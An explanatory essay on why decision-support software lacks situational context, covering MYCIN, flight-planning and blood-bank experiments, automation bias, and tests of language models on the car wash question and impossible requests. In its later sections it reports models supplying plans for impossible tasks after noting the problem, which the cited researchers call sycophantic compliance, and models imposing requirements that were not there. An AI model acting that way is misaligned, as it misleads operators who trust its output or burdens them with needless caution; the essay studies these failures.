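# Decision-support software, situational context and common sense, and what human operators add

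## What decision-support software is, and how it comes to lack context

Decision-support software gives a recommendation, a score or a warning to a person who then makes or confirms the decision. Airlines use it to plan flights, judges see its risk scores before they decide on bail, and doctors get its alerts as they prescribe drugs. The operator is the person who works with the software and can accept, change or reject its output.

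The fullest official description of decision-support software comes from medicine, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which programs it regulates as medical devices. To fall outside this regulation, a program must, among other things, support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and let the clinician review the basis for its advice. The clinician then weighs that advice along with "other information and factors of which the HCP [health care professional] is aware". The guidance makes the large assumption that the clinician has information the software lacks and will use it.

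Decision-support software comes in three main kinds. The oldest uses hand-written rules, in which a specialist specifies a condition and the program's response to it. For example, a rule might show a warning when a doctor prescribes a non-selective beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, to a patient with asthma. The program responds only to conditions that somebody thought of beforehand.

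Analysts build a statistical score by fitting a formula to past cases with known outcomes, rather than by writing out individual conditions. The formula gives each recorded variable a weight. One of the FDA's examples is a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Two patients with the same values get the same score, even if their lives are very different in other ways.

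Language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, have no fixed list of inputs. They can process a whole record, including free-text notes, and write advice in ordinary sentences, but they still make mistakes about context. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on British patient records and found that 86% of its failures were failures of contextual reasoning and 14% were factual.

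An invented example shows what "context" covers. Mrs Hart is 81, has diabetes, and can no longer see well enough to use her insulin pen. Her daughter gave her the injection every morning until she moved to another city three weeks ago. A blood test now shows that Mrs Hart's sugar is far too high, and the software recommends a second daily injection. That advice would be reasonable for many patients with the same result, but it is useless for Mrs Hart because nobody is giving her the first injection.

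The daughter's departure is situational context, meaning a fact about this case, place and moment on which the right decision depends. It was false a month ago, and the only way to learn it is to ask or look. Common sense is everyday knowledge of how things, people and institutions work, which nobody thinks to state. Here it means knowing that somebody has to give an injection, and that a person in another city can't do so every morning. No diabetes textbook would include that. The doctor needs both the fact and the common sense to realize that the daughter can no longer give the injections.

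Situational context also extends beyond the patient. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025) counts the diseases common in a region and its clinics' resources as part of that context. A contextual error is a recommendation that is sound in general but wrong for a particular case because it leaves out a circumstance. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical language models, describes such advice as "theoretically correct but practically unsuitable for the specific patient".

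### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The problem is much older than language models. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, described it in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), which discussed programs meant to encode a specialist's knowledge of one domain. He had been arguing for programs with common sense since 1958. The paper's main example was MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

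MYCIN worked by question and answer. The physician typed in the patient's name, sex and age, then the suspected bacteria and sites of infection, the symptoms and the laboratory results, always in single words or stock phrases. The program contained a collection of rules, each with a pattern and an action. MYCIN compared a rule's pattern with the facts in its database, carried out the action using those facts if they matched, and otherwise went on to another rule. These rules produced both the sequence of questions and the course of antibiotics recommended at the end. MYCIN also attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses and could display its reasoning so that the physician could decide whether to accept it.

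McCarthy reports that, within its field, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial disease when the experts had to perform in the same way. That condition presumably kept the experts from using anything they would have noticed at a patient's bedside.

McCarthy imagined a physician telling MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera also damages the intestines, and McCarthy pointed out that the patient would most likely die from the resulting loss of fluid long before the two weeks were up.

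More facts about this patient would not have corrected the advice. MYCIN's ontology, McCarthy's term for the set of things the program could hold information about, included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Its rules led from findings to a treatment without predicting what would happen to the patient, so a physician could not ask MYCIN what penicillin would do to this person. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the consequences of treatment, but the program contained only their conclusions.

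McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. For an operator, brittleness means that a program performs well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails abruptly in others. The danger is that it usually fails without warning. When a physician typed in a bacterium that was missing from MYCIN's list, the program replied "unrecognized response". That message was crude, but it at least put the physician on guard, whereas the ordinary-looking prescription in the cholera case did not.

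The example is a demonstration, and no patient came to harm. MYCIN had not entered routine use, and it wasn't designed for intestinal infections. McCarthy also thought that the physician would "presumably" know to treat the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to do it. When asked about this after the lecture, he said that the physician "is supposed to supply the common sense", and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any. The experts he consulted had already disagreed about this. Some thought doctors could safely have the program if somebody kept its database current, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of assuming their users are idiots, but he offered no evidence about what physicians did with such advice.

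### Why no rule can list all its exceptions

The obvious repair, a rule to replace lost fluids when the patient has cholera, would fix only that case. McCarthy had explained four years earlier, in *Circumscription* (1980), why the need for such repairs never ends. He called this difficulty the qualification problem.

McCarthy's example was the rule that a person can use a rowboat to cross a river, provided that it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anybody will still be able to think of another. McCarthy imagined posing a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If bridges are excluded, he suggests a helicopter. When told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak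 or that a sea monster might swallow it.

A rule to add an injection when Mrs Hart's sugar is high would have the same problem. It would need exceptions for when nobody is giving her existing injections, the pen is broken, the insulin spoiled when the fridge failed, or the laboratory mixed up two samples. A specialist could write exceptions for a year without finishing, and somebody would have to check every one before acting on the rule.

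People manage because they assume that things are normal and change their minds when they learn otherwise. In the 1984 essay, McCarthy gave the example that if you know he has a car, you may conclude that he could give you a ride. If you then hear that the car is being repaired, you drop that conclusion, but you return to it if you hear that the car will be ready in half an hour. Standard logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion that already follows. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when new premises can remove earlier conclusions.

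McCarthy formalized such reasoning with circumscription. The rule becomes that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only things preventing the crossing are those whose existence follows from the known facts. In logical terms, it considers only the interpretations of those facts in which "prevents the crossing" applies to as few things as possible. If the facts imply no obstacle, such as a leak, the program concludes that the boat can cross. If a leak is later added to the facts, the program withdraws that conclusion without any change to the rule.

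This deals with the writing of rules, but it can't supply the facts. McCarthy noted that the conclusion is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, by convention, nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or implies. That convention doesn't hold at a real river, so the same reasoning yields only a hypothesis. Software that treats a patient's record like the text of a puzzle will conclude that Mrs Hart is getting her injections, because nothing in the record suggests otherwise.

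Statistics doesn't remove the difficulty. McCarthy considered the suggestion of assigning a low probability to the bridge and the sea monster. He replied that people usually leave such things out of the set of possibilities altogether, so there is nothing to assign a probability to. A risk score has a similar limit, since it includes only variables that the analysts had. If missed injections are common among elderly people who live alone, a score that includes age and household may reflect that on average, but it can't identify Mrs Hart as someone who missed hers. Language models have an advantage, since the text they learn from contains a great deal of everyday knowledge and nobody has to write the exceptions down. They still have to use the relevant knowledge, and they sometimes fail to, even on simple everyday questions.

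### Three ways context goes missing

The news about Mrs Hart's daughter can get lost at three points before it reaches the recommendation, and each needs a different remedy.

Perhaps nobody recorded it. The daughter told a neighbour, and no doctor or nurse has asked. Neither a better model nor better-connected databases would help, because the fact isn't in any database. Somebody has to telephone, visit, or ask Mrs Hart who gives her the injections. If her doctor already knows, the doctor has contextual information, which is relevant information that the operator has and the software does not. Economists call it private information.

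In other cases, somebody recorded the information but the software never received it. A visiting nurse may have typed the news about the daughter into her notes, while the software takes in only diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. The remedy is to engineer the software to take in the notes, or at least to make the gap visible. The FDA recommends that the output show the clinician any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. This works for a blood test result that never arrived. It helps less with the news about the daughter, because a program can flag missing information only if its designers created a field for it.

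Supplying more context helps. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven language models on questions about wound care after an operation. The models' mean error was 68% when their only context was the patient's interaction. It fell to 63% when the researchers added a description of the procedure, and to 55% when they also added the postoperative-care handout. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so the direction of the change is more informative than the error rates themselves. The extra text also changed some of the mistakes. The description of the procedure gave the next step but did not show whether the patient had finished the current one, and some answers moved on too soon.

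The last possibility is that the software received the fact but did not apply it. The language model's input includes the nurse's note, word for word, yet the model still recommends a second injection. More data would not fix this. Either the developers have to change the model or its instructions and test it on similar cases, or the doctor has to go back to the note and draw the conclusion the model missed.

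*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gives a real example of a model failing to apply a rule from a medical guideline in its input. A woman's blood counts were still getting worse 72 hours after a caesarean. According to the guideline, a decline that continues past that point excludes uncomplicated HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, and suggests acute leukaemia. The model answered that she had persistent HELLP or a related disorder and did not mention leukaemia. It had given the recent birth more weight than the stated cut-off. Errors of this type were rare, but they were more frequent when the model had the whole guideline (1.99%) than when it had only the relevant excerpt (0.82%). Extra text would help if the model lacked information, but here it may have made the error more likely.

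The doctor can't tell these cases apart, because the screen shows a second injection in each one. To find out what went wrong, somebody has to compare Mrs Hart's record with her actual circumstances and with what the software received.

### What operators do with the advice

An override is an operator's decision against the software's recommendation. Mrs Hart's doctor overrides the software by arranging for a nurse to give the existing injection. *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An override may be a mistake. A doctor who simply distrusts software would also have rejected the second injection for Mrs Hart, but would reject it for a patient who needed it too.

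Automation bias means giving the software's output more weight than it deserves. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. It expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent, because there is too little time to consider anything else. Automation neglect means giving the output less weight than it deserves, as when a doctor who has dismissed fifty pointless alerts also dismisses the next one, which is correct. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias but has no matching clause on neglect.

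Complementarity means that an operator and software together do better than either would alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes methods intended to achieve this by using contextual knowledge that people have and the software lacks. That knowledge makes complementarity possible but does not guarantee it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that complementarity can be measured directly only after the decisions have been made. A hospital that has a doctor review the software's recommendations may therefore not know for some time whether the two do better together than the software alone.

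McCarthy left the common sense to the physician. The AI Act likewise relies on human overseers, although it also acknowledges that they tend to over-rely on the systems they oversee, as *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses. This works for Mrs Hart if her doctor knows that the daughter has gone, sees that this matters for the injection, and overrides the software's recommendation. It is disputed whether human overseers reliably do all three.

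## Flight planning and blood-bank software: experts given advice that misses part of the problem

McCarthy offered no evidence about what a physician would do with advice like MYCIN's. Ten years later, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reported a study in which airline pilots used a planning program that the researchers knew would make a bad recommendation in one of four cases. The researchers wanted to find out whether the pilots would use their own knowledge to reject that recommendation, and whether the program's design affected this.

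Airline crews often have to change their planned route or altitude in flight because of storms, closed runways, heavy traffic or a sick passenger. They work out the change with air traffic controllers and with the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. A good detour avoids bad weather without using too much fuel or making the flight very late.

The program, called the Flight-Planning Test Bed, displayed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. A second screen compared arrival time, remaining fuel and distance for up to four routes. Every pilot had these displays. The three versions of the program differed in how much of the route-finding the computer did:

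- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigational fix (a named point on the map) to the next. The computer then filled in altitudes, fuel and times.
- The constraints version added a search. The pilot set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer returned the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both tools and also proposed a route unasked as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Its default limits were no turbulence and no precipitation.

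Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines took part, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave them all the same four cases in the same order. They told the pilots in the automatic group that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original or develop their own.

The software's weather model left out uncertainty in the forecast, so its search treated a route just outside a predicted storm as no worse than one that stayed well away from it, and ranked the closer route higher if it was shorter. Pilots know that storms stray from their forecasts, but the Test Bed could not represent that knowledge, just as MYCIN could not represent death.

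### The storms between Cheyenne and San Antonio

This gap mattered in the third case. The flight had left Cheyenne for San Antonio two minutes earlier, and thunderstorms were scattered across a large area ahead. Some reached 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The pilot could go west or east. The eastern route ran between two severe storms in Texas, where summer thunderstorms are notoriously volatile. The two storms could have merged while the aircraft was between them. The route also passed extremely close to the predicted position of an intense storm. Layton and colleagues considered it a very poor choice.

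The computer recommended the eastern route when it was set to allow no turbulence or precipitation. If the pilot allowed a little of each, it recommended the western route, which was better. The automatic version defaulted to the stricter limits, which looked safest but produced the worse route.

| Version (ten pilots each) | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
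|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 | 5 |
| Constraints | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic | 4 | 9 |

The numbers are small, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the choice of route. An exact test of four in ten against one in ten gives a p-value of about 0.3, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Their claim that a design can "induce" 40% of pilots to pick a poor plan is also too strong. One pilot in the sketching group drew the same route with no suggestion from the computer, so some of the four might have chosen it anyway.

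More surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that the pilots who received a proposal they hadn't asked for compared more directions than anyone else, rather than simply accepting it. The difference between the groups was statistically significant.

### How a proposal changes an expert's judgement

Layton and colleagues asked the pilots to think aloud and used their comments to reconstruct what had happened. The clearest account is of the first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, with a line of thunderstorms across its path. All thirty pilots went north of the storm. Eighteen of the twenty who had the search tool took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north. The difference was significant, although every northern route was reasonable.

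The researchers traced it to a single fix on the map, where a sketcher had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north for another leg. He zoomed in to decide and saw how little room the shorter leg left beside the predicted storm, which led him to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One pilot said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Pilots who received a finished route mostly saw on the national map that it cleared the storm, checked the time and fuel, and took it. Only five of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed the airways that routes are built from, compared with all ten sketchers.

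Here the proposal did change which data the experts looked at. The researchers had made the same omission. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but didn't notice that this applied to the Portland flight until they saw the results.

The Texas case was different because the three groups displayed much the same weather information. The problem was how pilots compared the routes. Several pilots in the automatic group saw the computer's eastern route, worked out a western alternative, and rejected the alternative only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of it. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this strategy elimination by aspects, in which a person rejects an option on one criterion without weighing it as a whole. Having no other alternative, the pilots returned to the computer's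 route, which they had not examined in the same way. Its weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and nothing in the pilots' commentaries showed that they had considered this.

In the debriefing, one of these pilots and the sketcher who had gone east both said they would prefer the western route to the one they had just chosen. Both could recognise the better route, but neither chose it at the time. This is a serious problem for any arrangement that relies on the operator to supply the missing context.

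Layton and colleagues object to calling this "overreliance" because they consider the word too shallow to show a designer what to change. The behaviour still counts as automation bias, but that term covers both a pilot who never looks at the weather and one who studies it for ten minutes and then chooses badly, and these two pilots need different help.

Their explanation has limits too, because a pilot who says nothing about uncertainty may still have thought about it. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of timing. In the constraints version, the computer proposed a route only when asked, yet three pilots chose the poor one, compared with four when it proposed one unasked. No version required pilots to settle on a plan before seeing the computer's. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of having a ready-made route than about the effect of when it appears.

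### What the pilots lost without proposals

The second case, from Oakland to Joliet, counts against having pilots draw their own routes. A pilot could pass the storm on either side, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Nineteen of the twenty pilots with the search tool went north. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never opened the wind display. In the Texas case, another sketcher went east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

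So the software also made up for gaps in what the pilots noticed. Layton and colleagues reject the rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved, since involved people also make bad plans. They propose that the computer find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose, so that he has to look at the weather around both. They also suggest a warning when a route runs too close to a developing problem. They did not test either idea, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one. The warning would also require its designers to know beforehand what the route-finder overlooks. The researchers knew this here because they had picked the case to show such an oversight.

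In the fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the computer favoured a route north of an isolated storm. Ten of the thirty pilots went south because the storm was drifting north-east, although that route used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, so neither choice can clearly be counted as an error. Such an override may only mean that the operator is more cautious than the software's settings.

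The tool was intended for more than pilots, and the group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the second study as otherwise identical. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) considered the two groups together. They concluded that a computer's suggestion, if it comes early in a person's own work on a problem, can affect both how that person assesses the situation and how he or she evaluates the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision.

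The 1997 paper also lists four causes of brittleness. Designers may fail to anticipate a situation, or they may anticipate it but not foresee how the program will behave in it. They may build the program incorrectly. Or they may knowingly use an oversimplified model because a better one would cost too much, take too long or require technology that isn't available. The usual safeguard against all four is to have a person make the final decision, but the experiments showed that the software itself can weaken that safeguard.

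### Software that comments on the operator's work

Smith also worked with Stephanie Guerlain and others at Ohio State University on a different arrangement for blood banks, in which the expert does the work and the software comments on it. Some patients have antibodies against substances on other people's red blood cells, often because of an earlier transfusion or pregnancy. If they receive blood with the matching substance, the antibodies may destroy the new cells. A technologist therefore mixes the patient's plasma or serum with several samples of red cells whose surface substances are known, and works out from the pattern of reactions which antibodies are present. The pattern can be misleading, because a weak antibody may not react every time and two antibodies together can look like a third.

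Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested an expert system for this task that worked as a critic, comparing a person's steps and conclusions with its stored knowledge and responding when something looked wrong. One group of medical technologists solved four cases with the critic, while a control group had no decision support. The group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). Chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference, but the p-value doesn't measure how many errors the software prevented.

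This is stronger statistical evidence than the split in the Texas case, but it addresses a different question. Guerlain and colleagues compared getting the critic's comments with getting no help, whereas the flight-planning experiment compared different amounts of help. A critic that catches ordinary slips can lower the total number of errors even if technologists do badly whenever the critic is wrong. Finding out whether they catch its mistakes requires looking separately at cases the software can't handle, as Layton and colleagues did with the Texas storms.

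Blood-bank software has that weakness as well. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, which its publisher put online in 2020, starts from the reasoning errors that technologists make when they identify antibodies, and evaluates alternative software designs for reducing them. Designers have to deal with both the technologists' errors and the gaps in the program, and a remedy for the errors can make the gaps harder to notice.

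### Proposing compared with commenting

What happened on the Portland flight supports having software comment on a person's answer rather than propose its own first. People who have to build an answer must look at the details, and may notice there what the software leaves out. By the time the software responds, they have their own reasons to set against it. If the software proposes first, they only have to check an answer, and a single glance at the national map can seem like enough.

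Commenting doesn't correct the software's model, however. If the Test Bed had commented on each pilot's route in the Texas case after the pilot chose it, using its default limits, it would have warned of turbulence on the western route, which was a good choice, and given no warning about the bad choice of the eastern route. The missing warning is probably more dangerous than the misplaced one, because people can take a lack of criticism for approval and make what the FDA calls an error of omission.

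A critiquing system also makes more work for the operator, who has to do the whole task every time, including the routine cases that a proposing system would have handled well. In the Oakland case, the operator would have to sketch a route by hand and only then learn about the headwinds. The extra work seems reasonable in a blood bank, where a wrong identification can seriously harm a patient. It is harder to justify for a dispatcher with a long list of flights and little time for each.

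In a third arrangement, the software neither proposes an answer first nor comments late. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) considers how software might help pilots who have to choose another airport in an emergency. In what it calls recommendation-centric support, the system names an airport and then helps the crew evaluate it, so the pilots reason backwards from an answer. Under continuous support, the system helps pilots evaluate the airports and conditions around them throughout the flight, even when nothing is wrong. It gives no recommendation, to avoid biasing them. When something fails, the crew already knows its surroundings and can reason forwards to a decision. The sketching version did something similar by accident when it made pilots zoom in on the storm, but continuous support would spare them from drawing each leg.

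Neither Ohio experiment tested the effect of order directly. A direct test would give everyone the same software and the same cases, some beyond the software's competence, and randomly assign people to record their own answer before or after seeing the software's. After those experiments, Smith, Miller and colleagues (2017) were still asking, in *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, what guidance exists for designing systems that keep working when the technology passes the limits of its competence.

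### How far the old experiments carry over

The percentages come from ten pilots per version, sitting safely on the ground, so they don't show how often working crews accept bad routes. The fixed order of the cases may also have affected the result, because the pilots in the automatic group had already seen two good suggestions when they reached the Texas storms and had some reason to trust a third. People who use such software at work may see hundreds of good suggestions before a bad one, so the experiment could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

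The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what the person sees and does, not on whether the proposal comes from hand-written rules, a 1990s search program or a language model. A doctor who first reads that Mrs Hart needs a second injection may check whether it is safe for her and never ask who gives the first. The doctor can ask a language model for objections and alternatives, which wasn't possible with the Test Bed, but the model can't include the daughter's departure if it has no information about her.

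Airlines now routinely use software that proposes routes. Flyways, a program from Airspace Intelligence, alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, such as a small change that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of Flyways' suggestions during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, and the airline then licensed the software.

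That is far below the nine in ten who took the computer's route on the Portland flight, and these dispatchers had at least begun their own planning when the alert arrived. But an acceptance rate can't show whether they rejected the right suggestions. The other 68% could include many routes that dispatchers turned down because of information the program lacked, and many good ones that they ignored because they were busy. To separate the two, the airline would have to examine each rejected route and establish what the dispatcher knew.

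## The car wash question: everyday common sense in language models

Language models can draw on far more everyday knowledge than the Flight-Planning Test Bed could. But in February 2026, a question spread online that many of them got wrong, although it requires only what every driver knows. A Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking.

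If he walked, he would arrive at the car wash without the car. The car has to make the trip, so the distance is irrelevant, even though fifty metres is the only number in the question and would be a good reason to walk on most errands. The question doesn't mention that the car has to be there because everybody assumes it, just as McCarthy's river puzzle doesn't mention that the boat is sound.

### How many models recommended walking

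In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. The article is undated, but readers were discussing the results on Hacker News (2026), a forum for programmers, on 23 February. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain why, with no other instructions. Only 11 chose "drive" the first time. When Wunderlich asked ten more times, five models chose it every time, 15 sometimes, and 33 never. The five included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model. GPT-5.2 never got it right.

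Some of the right answers were luck. The first response from Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the extra food causes pollution. The responses in all ten later runs contained the same argument but recommended walking.

Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. (Wunderlich writes that people beat 48 models, but the published scores give 46.) More than a quarter of the people made the models' mistake. Many may have tapped a button without thinking, which a busy operator can do too. Others may have found the question ambiguous, since it doesn't mention where the car is. In another thread on Hacker News, a user reported that GPT-5.2 first recommended walking, then switched to driving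 when told the car was at home. But it is a strained reading to suppose that the car is already at the car wash, because then nobody could drive it there.

The same user got the answer "drive" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning modes on, which have a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Both models scored zero out of ten in Wunderlich's test, which used each provider's default settings. The user reported only single replies, but they suggest that the failure rate depends on the settings as well as the model.

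### What a right answer shows

A model might also choose "drive" because it favours driving in general. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test can reveal this only if it includes a matching question whose right answer is "walk". Somebody who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, doesn't need the car. A model that treats driving as the safe choice will still answer "drive" instead of changing its answer to suit the purpose of the trip.

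Li and colleagues first varied the distance, using seven models whose developers publish them in full, so that researchers can read off the probability of each answer. For each distance *d*, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they calculated a score:

*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

The score is positive when the model favours walking. They calculated it for the car wash and, as a comparison, for a trip to a coffee shop. If the need for the car settled the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead it fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as the coffee score did:

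*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving. In six of the seven models, the shift was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, so they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving even at short range, but only because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The need for the car therefore made driving more likely in all seven models, but none treated it as a strict requirement. This describes the models' answers, and Li and colleagues make no claim about their internal workings.

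Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Human raters had to agree on the answers before a pair went into the test. The researchers' measure, selectivity, is the share of trials in which a model chooses the more demanding option when the hidden requirement applies, minus the share in which it does so when the requirement is absent. A model that always chooses the demanding option gets every question like the car wash one right but has a selectivity of zero.

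Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option in nearly every trial that called for it, but also in 18% of those that didn't, which gives a selectivity of 0.82. The human raters scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs to keep. All ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there (in 12% to 39% of trials) more often than they missed a real one. The exception was questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. Models still often missed that requirement.

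Wunderlich's test would not detect this kind of needless caution, but it is a problem in decision-support software. A program that flagged the injection arrangements of every elderly patient would be right to flag Mrs Hart's, but her doctor might soon stop reading the flags.

### Mentioning the problem and carrying on

In the car wash question one of the two options works. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked at requests that nobody could carry out. Their test, SaliTrap, which they published in July, consists of 1,145 requests that each hide an impossibility among prices, distances and times. A correct reply points out the impossibility and doesn't supply a plan. The requests contain four kinds of trap:

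- A missing prerequisite means that a tool lacks a property the job needs. A worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, and the user asks how many trips that will take.
- In an environmental mismatch, the setting stops the tool from working. An expedition wants an economical plan for navigating by compass inside a strong magnetic field.
- A temporal or physiological violation reverses cause and effect, or assumes an ability that no body has. A student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score of an exam that is already over.
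- A rule mismatch offers something that an institution won't accept. A shopper intends to pay a supermarket in amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of requests, and eight models did so in less than 30%. The models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers.

A model could fail in two main ways. It missed the trap if its reply did the calculation without raising any objection. In other cases the reply mentioned the impossibility early on and then supplied the plan anyway, which Wu and colleagues call sycophantic compliance. The balance differed widely between models:

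| Model | Avoided the trap | Mentioned the problem but complied | Missed the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 avoided similar numbers of traps, but their failures would not give an operator the same warning. A reply that mentions the hole in the funnel before it schedules 38 trips still contains a warning, although anyone who reads only the final figure will miss it. When DeepSeek R1 failed, it usually gave no warning.

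Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases in which it recognised the trap. That percentage excludes the traps it avoided, and including them lowers it to about 62%. The 86.2% figure is also hard to reconcile with the table. It implies that GLM-5.1 recognised the trap only late in its reply in about 7% of cases, but the three outcomes shown account for all but less than 1% of cases.

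To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers retested four of them on requests where they had mentioned the problem but complied anyway. In one version, the researchers told the model that the request contained an impossible premise and asked it to identify the premise. In another, they dropped the task and asked only about the impossibility. Every model answered correctly in over 90% of cases in both versions. A gentler hint to check whether the task was realistic worked about as well with three of the models, but in only 60% of cases with Claude 4.6. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the common sense but that the framing of the task suppresses it.

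The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The replies had already mentioned the impossibility, so there was little doubt that the models could recognise it. The version without the task also seems to have given away the answer. It was built from a sentence stating the impossibility, such as that a funnel can't hold sand, so the model may only have had to agree. The researchers did not re-question the models about traps they had missed altogether, where their ability to recognise the impossibility is most in doubt.

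Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They put a general instruction before every request in the test, telling the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements. GLM-5.1 then missed 0.4% of the traps instead of 27.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 5.0% instead of 43.0%. Since the instruction didn't name any particular impossibility, the models must have identified the impossibilities themselves. They still avoided only 57.4% and 42.5% of the traps, respectively, so many replies noted the problem but went ahead anyway.

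Because every request in SaliTrap is impossible, the experiment can't show whether the instruction also made the models reject feasible tasks. This is a worry because one of Li and colleagues' prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions with a hidden requirement but didn't improve its selectivity on the paired questions. Only one of the 12 comparisons they planned in advance showed a real benefit from prompting.

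### Adding facts or changing the prompt

If a model fails to apply the information it has, a prompt that makes it do so should help more than extra information. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 trials per condition. With no other instructions, the model never recommended driving. In another condition, the prompt included facts about the user, such as that she was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. Those facts are enough to answer the question, but the model got only 30% right. It got 85% right when the prompt instead made it set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Jo took these four steps from a standard method of preparing for job interviews.

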